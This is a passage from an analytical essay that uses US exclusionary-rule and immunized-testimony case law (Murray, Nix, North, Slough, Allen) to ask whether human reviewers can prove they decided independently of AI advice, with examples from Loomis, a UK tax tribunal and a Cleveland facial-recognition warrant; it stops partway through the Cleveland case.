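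Scalia's answer deals with implausible assurances better than with plausible ones. The agents had just learned that two vehicles from the warehouse contained marijuana, so they had a good reason to want a warrant whether or not they had seen the bales. Their assurance is therefore believable, but it would be just as believable if they had been undecided until they went inside. A reviewer who followed correct AI advice poses the same problem. Stronger evidence in the file makes it more plausible that the reviewer would have reached the answer alone, but a reviewer who is mistaken about that can cite the same evidence.

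The two justices also disagreed about which hypothetical to consider. Marshall wanted to know whether the agents would have returned with a warrant if they had found the warehouse empty. Scalia thought this irrelevant and asked only whether they would have sought the warrant if they had never gone in.

For AI review, Marshall's question becomes "Would you have said 'match' if the system had said 'no match'?" and Scalia's becomes "Would you have said 'match' if the system had said nothing?" A reviewer could answer no to the first and yes to the second, because someone who would have said "match" unaided might still have deferred to a confident "no match" from the system. Only Scalia's question tests the same-decision claim.

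### Testing the file and testing the motive

Later courts made it easier to test the magistrate's decision. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Thompson, Jenkins v. United States*, from the Supreme Court's 2005 term, describes an Ohio case in which an agent unlawfully squeezed bags in a hotel room and felt brick-shaped objects. A colleague applying for a warrant left this out of the written application but mentioned it to the magistrate. The search turned up about 70 kilograms of cocaine.

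The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked whether the written application was enough without the remark. On a literal reading of *Murray*, it should have asked whether the remark affected the magistrate. The application described cash payment for the room, suspicious driving, criminal records, marijuana found on one of the men and a drug dog's reaction to their vehicle. The court held that these facts amounted to probable cause and ruled the cocaine admissible. According to the brief, other appeals courts had consistently used the same approach.

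Anyone with the application can repeat this test without reconstructing what the magistrate was thinking. But showing that a magistrate could properly have issued the warrant doesn't establish that this magistrate would have. The difference may be small for warrants, since probable cause requires only a fair probability that the search will find evidence. It is larger when a reviewer has to use discretion. A borderline forensic file might properly support either "match" or "inconclusive", so striking out the AI's advice would leave both answers open.

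Courts did not use this shortcut to decide what had motivated the officers. In *Restrepo* (1992), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit decided that the warrant application showed probable cause without the tainted facts, but it still sent the case back for a finding on whether the illegal search had motivated the officers to apply.

The government can lose because of the agents' motive for seeking a warrant. In *Siciliano*, agents had made a protective sweep (a quick check of the premises for safety) and seen what they believed to be contraband. The trial court found that they would not have sought a warrant without the sweep and excluded the evidence, and the First Circuit upheld that ruling.

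*Inevitable Discovery Independent Source*, a guide from the Alameda County District Attorney in California, lists the circumstances that help establish an officer's motive. Strong evidence includes the officer already writing the warrant application, or being on the way to the station to write it, before the illegal search. Courts can also consider the officer's testimony if it is plausible, the strength of the other evidence and the seriousness of the crime. Starting the application beforehand is evidence of the officer's actual decision, while the strength of the case and the seriousness of the crime show only what a sensible officer would probably have decided.

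### Nix and the search already under way

Sometimes the lawful discovery never happens because the illegal one comes first. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a case in *Nix v. Williams* (1984). Ten-year-old Pamela Powers disappeared in Des Moines, Iowa, on December 24, 1968. The suspect, Robert Williams, surrendered in another city, and the police promised his lawyer that they would not question him on the drive back. A detective nevertheless began a conversation that led Williams to take the officers to her body. The Court had already ruled, in an earlier appeal, that the detective had violated Williams's right to a lawyer. At his second trial, the prosecution argued that evidence about the body was admissible because searchers would have found the body without his help.

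The state had considerable evidence for this argument. About 200 volunteers had started searching that morning and were moving west through two counties. Ruxlow, the state agent in charge, had marked highway maps into grids, assigned an area to each team of four to six people, and told them to check ditches and culverts. He called off the search at about 3 p.m., when he heard that Williams was cooperating. The body lay beside a culvert two and a half miles from where the search had stopped. One estimate in the record was that the teams would have found it in another three to five hours.

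The prosecution's evidence was weaker for Polk County, where the body was, because Ruxlow had not yet marked up the map of that county. Williams argued that the plan to continue there was an after-the-fact rationalization. Ruxlow testified that he had already obtained the map and would have extended the same grid across it, and the courts that heard him believed him. So even in this case, the prosecution relied partly on a person's testimony about what he would have done. But the judges could check that testimony against a search whose direction, method and instructions did not depend on Williams's statements.

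The Court required the prosecution to prove inevitable discovery by a preponderance of the evidence. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, argued that the prosecution should bear the burden of proof and the risk of error because its violation had created the uncertainty about what the searchers would have found. He accepted the preponderance standard because the evidence about the search was objective and the defense could test it. Justice Brennan wanted clear and convincing evidence because he thought that a finding about something that never happened was different in kind from a finding about something that did.

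### What happened and what would have happened

*The Inevitable Discovery Exception to the Exclusionary Rule*, an FBI bulletin, explains that an independent source requires an actual lawful seizure, while inevitable discovery requires only a hypothetical one. In *United States v. Leake* (1996), the Sixth Circuit called inevitable discovery "conceptually more problematic" for this reason. The judges asked what would have happened from the moment just before the illegal search, and said that courts should keep speculation to a minimum by focusing on "demonstrated historical facts capable of ready verification or impeachment". This standard, which comes from *Nix*, limits the kind of evidence a court can use, but the court must still reach a conclusion about a hypothetical.

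*Murray* shows that the line between the two exceptions is less clear than these descriptions suggest. The agents did search the warehouse a second time, but whether that search was independent depended on what they would have done without the first, which is as hypothetical as where Ruxlow's volunteers would have gone next. A second event helps to prove independence only if the people responsible for it had not seen what the first revealed, or had committed to the second before seeing it. Marshall thought the clearest case was one in which a separate team, shielded from what the illegal search had revealed, found the same evidence lawfully.

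A hypothetical discovery usually depends on several steps, and each one adds doubt. In *Nix*, the searchers had to continue, cross the county line, reach the right grid and look by the culvert. Suppose each of four such steps was 80 percent likely, given the ones before it. Each step alone would meet the preponderance standard, but the probability of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, which falls below the standard. The steps in *Nix* were probably much more certain than that. The Alameda guide quotes a Second Circuit ruling that requires "a high level of confidence" that every necessary contingency would have been resolved in the government's favor.

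Courts also distinguish between what the police would have done and what they could have done. According to the same guide, judges ordinarily reject an inevitable discovery claim from officers who had enough evidence for a warrant but chose to search without one. If being able to get a warrant were enough, officers would rarely need to apply for one. A reviewer who says "I could have worked this out myself" makes the same inadequate argument.

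Some courts have moved further from the facts of *Nix*. Farb, in *The Inevitable Discovery Exception to the Exclusionary Rule*, describes a ruling under a state constitution that does not always require an investigation to be under way when the illegality occurs. Bloom (1992), in *Inevitable Discovery*, concluded that lower courts had stretched the exception beyond what the Supreme Court envisioned and had seriously weakened the warrant requirement. An organization that used the looser version for AI review could defend almost any decision by asserting what its staff would normally have done.

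### Applying the tests to a reviewer

*Murray*'s question about the warrant corresponds to asking why a reviewer looked at something. Laura, the forensic analyst whose system suggested a suspect, may have opened the suspect's files only because of the suggestion. If so, her decision to open them came from the AI, even though the files are real and she may have read them carefully. A log showing that she had opened them, or listed them as her next step, before she saw the suggestion would be like a warrant application that an officer started before the illegal entry. If the system also chose which cases reached her desk, its influence began before she saw any recommendation.

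The next test is of the material Laura relied on. Someone could take her written reasons, strike out the AI's recommendation and see whether the remaining evidence supports "match". To follow *Silverthorne*, they would also have to strike out anything she found only because the system highlighted it, so her notes would have to show how she came to each fact. Passing this test supports only the claim that "match" was a reasonable answer. Whether Laura would have given that answer without the AI depends on how strongly the evidence ruled out other answers.

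The search in *Nix* corresponds to a routine already under way. Suppose a hospital assigns two radiologists to every scan, and the first accidentally sees the AI's reading before recording an opinion. If the schedule already named a second radiologist who hadn't seen it, the hospital can show that somebody would have read the scan without the AI. A general policy of seeking second opinions in difficult cases would be much weaker evidence, because someone would still have had to judge this case difficult.

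But the schedule proves only that a second radiologist would have read the scan, not that they would have reached the same result. Ruxlow's volunteers only had to look in the right place, whereas the second radiologist would also have to agree with the first. If unaided radiologists agree on 80 percent of similar scans, the hospital has roughly an 80 percent case for the same result, even if the second reading was certain to happen. It would also be proving only that the hospital would have reached that result, not that the first radiologist would have. Inevitable discovery makes no such distinction, because it doesn't matter which searcher would have found the body.

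### Where the analogy fails

The exclusionary rule exists to discourage misconduct, but showing a reviewer AI advice is usually lawful, and hospitals and agencies buy these systems for their staff to use. There is no obvious reason to throw out a good decision just because the reviewer can't prove that the advice made no difference. The sensible consequence is only that the organization should not call the decision independent. The comparison with the exclusionary rule is closer where reviewers are required to decide before seeing the advice, because showing it early then breaks a rule that somebody wants to enforce.

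Stevens's reason for placing the burden on the prosecution also applies only in part. An organization that shows its reviewers lawful advice has not committed a violation, but it has created uncertainty about Y(0) that it could easily have reduced by recording each reviewer's opinion before showing the advice. That seems a good reason to make the organization prove any claim of independence it makes.

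The more serious difference is that these courts were dealing with physical evidence rather than a judgment. The agents did not change the 270 bales by looking at them, so a lawful search could find them again. Physical evidence can change, and courts check whether it would have. In *Nix*, the Iowa trial court found that freezing temperatures would have kept the body in essentially the same condition until the searchers arrived. In a California case described in the Alameda guide, the police unlawfully found a car that had been in a hit-and-run. The court admitted testimony about the damage because officers would have traced the car eventually, but excluded testimony about fresh raindrops on it because they would not have arrived in time to see them.

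A judge can use weather reports or a timetable to work out how an object would have changed, but nobody has a comparable way to work out how a particular reviewer's reading of a scan would have developed without the AI's advice. Sending the reviewer back to the scan doesn't help, because they have still seen the AI's answer. The Court did reject the argument that police cannot "cleanly" seize an object twice, but that case involved bales rather than a person's judgment.

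The agents' decision to seek the warrant is therefore the part of *Murray* closest to AI review, because it was a human judgment made after exposure. The Court could not resolve that part from the record. The warrant also had the advantage of a magistrate who knew nothing about the bales. In ordinary AI review, the person who saw the advice also makes the decision, so nobody is in the magistrate's position unless the organization brings in a reviewer who hasn't seen the advice. Courts face the problem of exposure more directly when a witness has heard immunized testimony, which prosecutors may not use against the person who gave it.

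## How courts test a witness who has seen forbidden testimony

A witness's memory, unlike the bales in *Murray*, can change after the witness hears someone else's account. American courts face this problem when the government compels a suspect to talk, promises not to use the answers, and later calls a witness who has read them. Judges must then work out how much of the testimony still comes from the witness's own memory. None of these cases involved AI, so applying them to reviewers is again an analogy, though a closer one than the comparison with searches.

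### Testimony the government has promised not to use

The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution allows people to refuse to give evidence against themselves. The government can override a refusal by granting immunity. It can promise never to prosecute the witness for the matter, or only that it will not use the testimony, or anything derived from it, against them. The narrower promise, called use immunity, still allows a prosecution, which could be tainted by the testimony.

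Witnesses in California challenged use immunity in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972). They argued that compelled testimony might give prosecutors a lead or a name, and that nobody could identify all the subtle ways it had helped. The Supreme Court upheld use immunity but put the burden of proof on the prosecution. A defendant need only show that he testified under immunity about related matters. The prosecution must then prove that all its evidence came from a source "wholly independent" of that testimony, and merely denying taint is not enough.

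As with illegal searches, the baseline is what would have happened otherwise. Powell wanted to leave both sides in substantially the same position as if the witness had stayed silent. His rule doesn't make subtle influence easier to trace, but it determines which side loses when nobody can trace it. Most courts have since required proof by a preponderance of the evidence.

### The witnesses who watched Oliver North

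In the 1980s, American officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and diverted some of the money to rebels in Nicaragua. Oliver North, a former member of the National Security Council staff, testified about this to Congress under use immunity in July 1987, for six days on live television. An independent counsel, a specially appointed prosecutor, charged him, and a jury convicted him on three counts in May 1989.

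The trial judge was satisfied that the prosecutors had avoided North's testimony and had identified their witnesses without it. He accepted that the testimony had refreshed many witnesses' memories, but thought this did not matter as long as they told the truth. North appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *United States v. North* (1990), two of the three judges disagreed and set the convictions aside.

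In the judges' view, the prosecution uses compelled testimony whenever its witnesses rely on it to refresh their memories, focus their thoughts, organize what they say or change an earlier account, even if the resulting evidence is true. The judges imagined a witness who has forgotten certain events, sits in the gallery while the defendant gives a compelled account of them, and then remembers. Everything the witness then says may be true and drawn from experience, but the prosecution would not have had it without the compelled account. This definition covers how the witness arrived at an answer as well as the answer itself, so a prosecutor who has to disprove "use" must prove something very like the no-influence claim.

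Robert McFarlane, a former National Security Advisor, troubled the judges most. He had testified to Congress before North did. After North's appearance he asked to return, and he then revised parts of his account and recalled things he had not remembered before. He later became a key prosecution witness. A CIA lawyer on a team that prepared colleagues to testify had watched most of North's testimony, taped it and annotated the transcripts.

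Prosecutors had instructed witnesses not to repeat anything they had learned from North. The appeal judges thought this inadequate and accepted North's argument that witnesses could not filter every answer according to when they had first learned the information. An organization that tells reviewers to disregard AI advice asks them to do the same kind of filtering.

The D.C. Circuit ordered a new hearing that would go through the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. The prosecution could meet its burden by showing either that a witness had never seen or heard North's testimony, or that prosecutors had "canned" (recorded and stored) all of the witness's evidence before the exposure. The judges explained that the burden was heavy, even though the standard was only a preponderance of the evidence, because the court had to exclude any testimony that fell short of it.

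### Whether the earlier record is compulsory

The independent counsel asked the judges to reconsider. In November 1990 they issued a second opinion, also called *United States v. North* (1990), and explained that they had not made recording compulsory. Prosecutors "may" meet their burden with a recording, but they can also prove a lack of influence by any other means. The judges warned that this could be "extremely difficult" without a record. Some witnesses might honestly say that they could not tell how much the exposure had affected them, and that uncertainty would count against the prosecution.

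The judges allowed that a trial judge could safely find no taint if a witness had seen only a newspaper headline about North's testimony. They were stricter about a witness's motive for testifying. A witness who speaks entirely from personal knowledge may still be a product of the compelled testimony if hearing it prompted them to come forward.

Chief Judge Wald's dissent in *United States v. Oliver L. North* makes the best case for a looser test. She called a general requirement to record testimony beforehand "unworkable" because one witness's statement often suggests new questions for another, so an answer may be missing from the early record only because nobody had thought to ask. She also worried that officials who wanted to protect a colleague could deliberately watch the testimony to disqualify themselves as witnesses.

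Wald would have required prosecutors to show they had found and questioned their witnesses independently. Witnesses would be told to rely on personal knowledge, and the defense would receive all their recorded statements. The trial judge would then have to hold a hearing only if the defense produced specific evidence of taint, such as a contradiction between a witness's recorded statement and later testimony. The majority replied that McFarlane's change of story should satisfy even this test.

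Wald's objection to compulsory recording is weaker for AI review. A criminal investigation develops over months, but a reviewer often has one file and one question, and can write down a provisional answer in a minute or two. Her own proposal would also work badly without an early record, because an affected person can't point to a contradiction with a judgment that nobody wrote down.

In 1991, at the new hearing on North's convictions, McFarlane testified that North's account had affected his own, and the prosecution abandoned the case.

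### Sorting the evidence line by line

The D.C. Circuit clarified how this sorting works in a case that followed a shooting in Baghdad. On September 16, 2007, guards from the private security company Blackwater were blocking traffic at Nisur Square when a shooting killed 14 Iraqi civilians and wounded 20. Within days, the guards gave the State Department written statements on a form that included a promise not to use them in a criminal case. Journalists obtained the statements and published parts of them. Adam Frost and Matthew Murphy, two members of the guards' team who became prosecution witnesses, read the news reports.

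The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held a three-week hearing with 25 witnesses, including the entire prosecution team. The judge found that the news reports had tainted everything Frost and Murphy said and much of the other evidence, and dismissed the charges against all five defendants.

Judge Williams's opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *United States v. Slough* (2011) reversed that decision for four of them. The trial judge had treated each witness's evidence as a single lump, and Williams wanted the court to separate it into points. A point with no counterpart in the compelled statements could not be tainted, unless the statements had in some subtler way caused the witness to speak up. If a point did have a counterpart, the court had to consider whether it could also have come from another source.

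The evidence often had possible sources other than the guards' statements. The news articles that drew on the guards' statements about coming under attack also quoted company representatives who said the same. The locations of damaged vehicles and bullet strikes would have led investigators to look for shell casings from incoming fire, whatever the guards had said. A witness who saw what happened may also need no outside source.

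Williams also rejected the trial judge's reason for excluding Frost's journal, which was that the news reports were "a cause" of Frost's writing it. Williams held that the prosecution could use the journal if it proved, by a preponderance of the evidence, that Frost would have written it without exposure to the defendants' statements. He relied on an earlier decision that had drawn on *Mt. Healthy*, the case of the teacher and the school board. He reasoned that excluding evidence the government would have had anyway would leave the government worse off than if the suspects had stayed silent.

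This is the same-decision claim applied to a piece of evidence. Under *Slough*, the prosecution can admit that compelled statements played a part and still win by proving that they made no difference in the end, although the opinions in North's case sometimes read as if any influence on a witness would defeat the prosecution. The test is still demanding because the prosecution must meet it for each disputed point and each defendant.

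### Robson's marked-up transcripts

*United States v. Allen* concerned LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that a panel of banks set each day by estimating what it would cost them to borrow. American prosecutors accused Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, who had worked in the London office of the Dutch bank Rabobank, of adjusting the bank's estimates to suit its own traders.

In 2013, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority compelled Allen and Conti to answer questions under threat of imprisonment. It also interviewed their colleague Paul Robson, who denied any improper conduct at the bank. The authority later opened a case against Robson and, following its normal procedure, sent him the evidence, including their testimony. He studied it over two or three days, underlining and circling passages and taking about five pages of notes.

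An American case then replaced the British one. Robson pleaded guilty and agreed to help the prosecutors. His information went to the grand jury that indicted Allen and Conti, and he testified at their trial in 2015. The jury convicted both, and the judge sentenced Allen to two years in prison and Conti to a year and a day.

By then Robson's account was very different from the one he had given in London. He had told the British investigators that he didn't really know how the bonuses worked, because Allen made those decisions. He later circled passages about bonuses in Allen's transcript, and at the trial he described the "bonus pool" much as Allen had. He also told the jury about an altercation between two colleagues that he had not mentioned in London. It was unclear whether he had seen it or only read about it.

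After the verdict, the trial judge held a two-day hearing on taint and ruled that Robson's evidence had an independent source in his "personal experience and observations". This was plausible, since Robson had sat near the defendants and submitted interest rates himself. But personal experience explains only how he could have known these things, not whether he would have remembered them, or said them in the same way, if he had never opened the transcripts. Similarly, a reviewer who cites "professional judgment" as the source of a decision doesn't show that they would have made the same decision without seeing the AI's advice.

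In *United States v. Allen* (2017), the Second Circuit reversed the convictions and dismissed the indictment. By the prosecution's count, Robson had covered 58 topics at the trial, of which 27 also appeared in Allen's compelled testimony and 18 in Conti's. At the hearing, he told prosecutors that reading the transcripts had not informed his testimony in any way. But he never claimed that he could separate out the effects of his reading on any particular topic, and prosecutors never asked whether the reading had refreshed his memory.

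His other answers weakened the denial. He said he had learned no new facts from the transcripts, but then agreed that he had learned from them about conversations he had not been part of. In August 2015 he declared that he remembered disagreeing with some of what Allen and Conti had said, but in December he could not remember whether he had disagreed with Conti.

The Second Circuit held that a "bare, generalized denial of taint" is insufficient as a matter of law when a witness has had substantial exposure to forbidden testimony and has materially changed their own testimony since. The rule applies only if the witness's earlier account was significantly different and less incriminating. In such cases, a trial judge can't accept the denial as proof, even after finding the witness believable. The court did not decide how hard the prosecution's task would be with no earlier account or a consistent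 one, or whether prosecutors must rule out influence so subtle that it leaves no trace.

The judges borrowed part of their reasoning from the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Poindexter* (1991), an appeal by North's former superior. Under that decision, a heavily exposed witness must persuasively claim to be able to separate the effects of the exposure from the rest of what they know. If the witness can't, the prosecution can't make up for it with the same witness's other statements unless it shows that those are untainted. A reviewer's notes would have the same problem if they were written after the advice appeared.

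Robson's story may have changed for reasons unrelated to the transcripts. When the British interviewed him, he had every reason to deny wrongdoing. By the trial, he had pleaded guilty and stood to gain from cooperating. That could explain why he now admitted the scheme, and perhaps why he said more about bonuses. The prosecution lost because it could not prove that reading the transcripts hadn't changed his evidence. The decision doesn't establish that it had, and the convictions might well have survived if the defendants had been required to prove it.

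The Second Circuit also saw no point in a second hearing on taint. The lawyers had shown Robson important parts of the transcripts again during the first hearing, so a second would have tested a witness even more exposed to the testimony.

### How prosecutors try to avoid the problem

In the LIBOR investigation, the U.S. Justice Department had agreed with the British authority to keep a "wall" between their inquiries. Under a "day one/day two" procedure, American investigators interviewed witnesses before the British did, so that the Americans could not learn anything from the answers the British compelled. The wall kept the testimony away from the prosecutors, but the British authority still sent the transcripts to a future witness.

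Before North testified, his prosecutors sealed their evidence and their theories of the case. They also kept a file of the times their staff came across his testimony. In the Blackwater case, prosecutors realized that their main witnesses had read the leaked statements, so they took a redacted version of the case to a second grand jury.

Independence is much easier to prove when the person never saw the forbidden testimony. A Department of Justice brief describes a 1986 hearing at which a prosecutor and three FBI agents each testified that they had not read the defendant's compelled testimony. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Kilroy* (1994), the entire indictment rested on one witness, and the trial judge found that the witness had received none of the protected information before testifying.

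These people were also giving evidence about themselves, but they were describing an event. A person usually knows whether they have read a transcript, and someone else can check who received a copy. Robson had to describe an effect on his own memory, and the experiments on self-report suggest that people can be sincerely wrong about such effects.

### When exposure does not stop a prosecution

Many prosecutions go ahead even though the defendant gave compelled testimony. In *United States v. Romano* (1978), the trial judge held a three-day hearing and found that the government's evidence came from sources completely independent of the defendant's testimony to the Senate. In *United States v. De Diego* (1975), the appeals court reversed a judge who had dismissed a case without letting prosecutors try to prove that it was free of taint.

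Courts have disagreed more about prosecutors who have seen the testimony. In *McDaniel* (1973), a prosecutor read three volumes of a suspect's testimony without knowing it was immunized, and then obtained an indictment. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, ruled against the prosecution because the prosecutor could not have wholly erased the testimony from his mind while preparing the case.

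Most appeals courts that have considered the question since then have been more lenient. In *Mariani* (1988), the Second Circuit declined to bar a prosecution merely because the testimony might have "tangentially influenced" a prosecutor's thinking. The First Circuit agreed in *Serrano* (1989), reasoning that a stricter rule would give suspects complete immunity as soon as anyone on the prosecution team had seen their testimony. In *Slough*, Williams took the same view, at least for the decision to indict.

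These judges did not find that exposure had left the prosecutors' decisions unchanged. Williams had to assume that compelled statements had motivated the decision to charge two of the guards, because the government had not challenged that finding. He still upheld the government's position, partly because a contrary rule would require courts to make complex judgments about what caused prosecutors' decisions. On this view, the Fifth Amendment restricts the evidence that the government uses against a person, not what influences the decision to charge them.

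A reviewer's work resembles that of both a witness and a prosecutor. Laura, the forensic analyst, is like a witness when she reports that a file contains a certain message, and like a prosecutor when she weighs the facts and decides that the suspect matches. Courts have a detailed method for testing what a witness reports, but most have chosen not to test what a prosecutor decides. The analogy is therefore more useful for testing a reviewer's reasons than for testing the final judgment.

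### What a reviewer would have to show

In this invented example, Laura's report contains four statements, and she wrote nothing down before seeing the system's suggestion. Someone now applies the method from *Slough*.

| Statement in Laura's report | In the system's output? | Other possible source | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect's phone was near the scene | No | Phone records she searched herself | Untainted, unless the suggestion prompted the search |
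| The suspect sent the victim a threat | Yes | First page of the police file | Untainted if she would probably have used it anyway |
| Two photographs show the same jacket | Yes | The photographs, among thousands of others | Tainted unless she can show that she would have found them |
| The suspect is a match | Yes | Her own weighing of the evidence | Depends on the same-decision claim |

Much of Laura's work can still count under this method. Her discovery about the phone has value even though she also saw the system's advice, and anyone could read the threat on the first page. But people care about the last row, her conclusion, and separating the evidence can't settle whether she reached it independently. Whenever a reviewer agrees with the AI, the reviewer's conclusion is also in the advice.

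Laura could make a stronger case if she had recorded a provisional conclusion and her reasons before the suggestion appeared. Anything she left unchanged would then predate the suggestion. If she had first written "no match" and later changed her mind, her statement that the system hadn't affected her would be in the same position as Robson's denial. She would need to show that something other than the advice changed her mind, such as a laboratory result that arrived in the meantime.

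An early record can therefore hurt the party that keeps it, as Robson's British interview hurt the prosecution. An organization might prefer no record, since the *Allen* rule on bare denials depends on a contrast with an earlier account. Keeping no record makes sense only if the affected person has to prove influence. If the organization has to prove independence, it would face the kind of task that the D.C. Circuit called extremely difficult without a record to help it.

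A conviction can also stand despite tainted evidence if the prosecution proves beyond a reasonable doubt that the jury would have reached the same verdict without that evidence. The prosecution could not prove this in *Allen*, because Robson was the only person who had told investigators that Allen instructed colleagues to adjust the rates. The prosecution's argument is again a same-decision claim, but the standard of proof is far stricter, and the estimate from the Dane County bail hearings would fall well short of it.

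Few AI reviews would justify such strictness. The government forced North, Allen and Conti to speak, and courts enforce its promise even when the tainted evidence is true and a guilty person may go free. Seeing AI advice usually breaks no such promise.

A strict test is easier to justify when the opinion's value depends on the reviewer's independence. If a forensic examiner tells a court that they independently confirmed a machine's match, the jury may count two pieces of evidence when there is only one. A court could reasonably ask that examiner for an earlier record, or for a point-by-point account of the source of each reason, and refuse to accept a bare denial. It could still hear the examiner's opinion without counting it as a second confirmation.

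## Cases in which officials said the AI did not decide

A Wisconsin judge said a prison sentence would have been the same without a computer's output. A British tax judge used AI to summarize the parties' arguments but said he weighed them himself. Prosecutors in Ohio argued that ordinary detective work justified a search regardless of what a facial recognition system had suggested. None of these claims had to pass the tests from *Murray* or *Allen*.

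### A sentence that "would have been exactly the same"

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS is a commercial program that compares a defendant's record and interview answers with data on other offenders and rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. It rated Loomis high on all three scales.

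The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless called them "factors in determining the appropriate sentence". The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized".

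Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. The judge refused, saying that COMPAS had only reinforced what the other factors already showed and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" if the report had never mentioned COMPAS.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the majority, relied mainly on the judge's own explanation at that later hearing. The court found the explanation consistent with the sentencing transcript, in which the judge had discussed the gravity of the offense, Loomis's character and the need to protect the public. Loomis didn't argue that the other factors were too weak to support the sentence, and his lawyer acknowledged that he would not have challenged it if the judge had never referred to COMPAS. He argued that judges should never consider the score, so other good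 reasons for the sentence could not make up for the error. The court disagreed and found that the judge had given the score "little or no weight".

The burden of proof also favored the judge. A Wisconsin defendant who says that a sentence rests on an improper factor has to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The court applied this rule to Loomis's complaint that COMPAS takes gender into account, and he lost. Under *Mt. Healthy*, once Loomis showed that the factor had played a part, the state would have had to prove that the decision would have been the same without it.

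The transcript is good evidence that a judge could reasonably have imposed this sentence without COMPAS. As evidence that this judge would have done so, it is stronger for the refusal of probation than for the length of the sentence. Loomis had gone back into custody while on parole at least five times and had picked up four new charges or arrests while on probation, so a judge who had never seen a score might easily have refused him probation. But "exactly the same" also covers the length of the sentence. The two charges carried a maximum of 17 years and six months, nothing in the judge's reasons leads to one particular number within that range, and anchoring is known to shift numerical judgments.

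The word "reinforced" is also a problem, because COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history and a high score therefore partly repeats facts the judge already had. This overlap makes it more believable that the judge would have made the same decision without the score, since the score may have added little. But the judge may also have counted the same evidence twice. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, keeps its formula secret, so the judge could not tell how much of the score was new information.

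The court did require judges who use COMPAS in later cases to explain the other factors that "independently support the sentence imposed". This is similar to striking the tainted facts from a warrant application and checking what remains. Judges will usually find the rule easy to satisfy, because defendants with high scores tend to have long records. It matters more for someone like the offender in an example from Wisconsin's corrections department, who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age, and has a history of failed supervision but no violent offense. COMPAS will rate that person a medium or high risk for violence, and a judge who agreed would have to find other support for that conclusion.

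### Considering a score and relying on it

One concurring justice in *Loomis* criticized the majority for using "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. The justice wrote that a judge may consider a COMPAS score as one factor among many, but that relying on it for the sentence would violate due process.

Letting judges "consider" a score permits exposure and probably some influence, while "rely" seems to describe a case in which the same-decision claim is false. But a factor is worth considering only if it can change a decision. If judges consider scores in a thousand cases, the scores should tip at least a few close ones, which the judges would have decided differently without them. The concurrence could answer that a score may usefully affect smaller matters, such as drug testing or how often someone reports to an officer. But the majority also allowed judges to use scores when deciding whether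 to divert low-risk offenders from prison, where tipping a close case matters a great deal.

The distinction between considering a score and relying on it is hard to enforce, because a judge who did either can give the same reasons and honestly call the score one factor among many. A second concurring opinion asked judges to explain the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record, where an appeals court could read the explanation. That would show whether the judge had thought critically about the score, but not what the sentence would have been without it.

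### A summary written before the weighing begins

In August 2025, a British tribunal judge disclosed his use of AI although no one had challenged it. The case, *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (McNall, 2025), involved eleven tax appeals with about £15 million at stake. The taxpayers wanted HMRC, the UK tax authority, to hand over more documents, and McNall granted part of the request. At the end of the decision, he explained that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a private tool provided to judges, mainly to summarize the documents. He said he had treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and done no legal research with the AI. He described the judgment, by which he meant weighing the arguments and framing the order, as "entirely mine".

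McNall thought the application suited this approach because it was a separate question of case management that he could decide without a hearing. The parties had made all their arguments in writing, and he heard no evidence and didn't have to decide whether anyone was honest. These reasons are sensible because a judge can check a summary of a written argument against the original, whereas a summary of testimony loses the hesitations and tone of voice that may affect whether the judge believes a witness.

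His claim is narrower than the one in *Loomis* and harder to fault. He says Copilot gave him no recommendation. But a summary read before weighing the arguments can influence that weighing through what it leaves out, which argument it puts first and how strongly it words each point. Checking the summary for accuracy will catch false statements, but omissions are harder to catch because every sentence may be true. To notice what is missing, the reader has to go back to the full document with an open mind.

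McNall concluded that HMRC's search for documents had been inadequate, partly because the taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that were not on HMRC's list. If a summary had left out the eight documents and included only "the appellants criticize HMRC's search", it would have been accurate, but a judge who relied on it might have found the criticism much less persuasive.

Since the eight documents appear in the decision, that omission either didn't happen or did no harm. Other features of the decision also suggest close reading. McNall refers to specific correspondence from 2009 and 2011, works through five possible reasons why HMRC had not mentioned it, and makes an order that neither side had proposed. None of this proves that the summaries had no influence, but it is better evidence than his assurance.

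The legal standard he cites requires similar evidence. It must be clear "from a fair reading of the decision" that the judge exercised independent judgment. A fair reading can show that somebody reasoned carefully about the case, but it can't reveal an argument that the judge missed and would have found important. Readers can't look for such an argument themselves because the decision does not reproduce the summaries.

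McNall also wrote that his name was on the decision and that he was responsible for it. He would be responsible for the decision even if the summaries influenced it, just as a judge is fully responsible for a decision that a clerk's memo influenced. Accepting responsibility is therefore not evidence of independence.

### A face match, a warrant and two suppression orders

On February 14, 2024, street cameras in Cleveland, Ohio, recorded a man fatally shooting another man. Detectives followed the gunman on video to the area around an apartment building at 403 East 152nd Street and began watching it through live cameras. Six days later, they saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothes and gait go from there to a store. They sent stills from the store's video to a fusion center, an office that shares intelligence among police agencies. The center ran them through Clearview AI, a face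 search engine built on billions of photographs taken from the internet.

The center replied that Qeyeon Tolbert was a "likely match". Detectives learned that he was on parole and listed Apartment 1 in the building as his address. A judge signed a search warrant that day, and police searching the apartment found a gun and clothing like the suspect's.

Detective Michael Legg wrote in his warrant application that police had "received an identification" of the suspect using the fusion center. He did not mention facial recognition, and he left out Clearview's disclaimer that the results were investigative leads that investigators should verify independently.

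The case has since gone back and forth between two courts:

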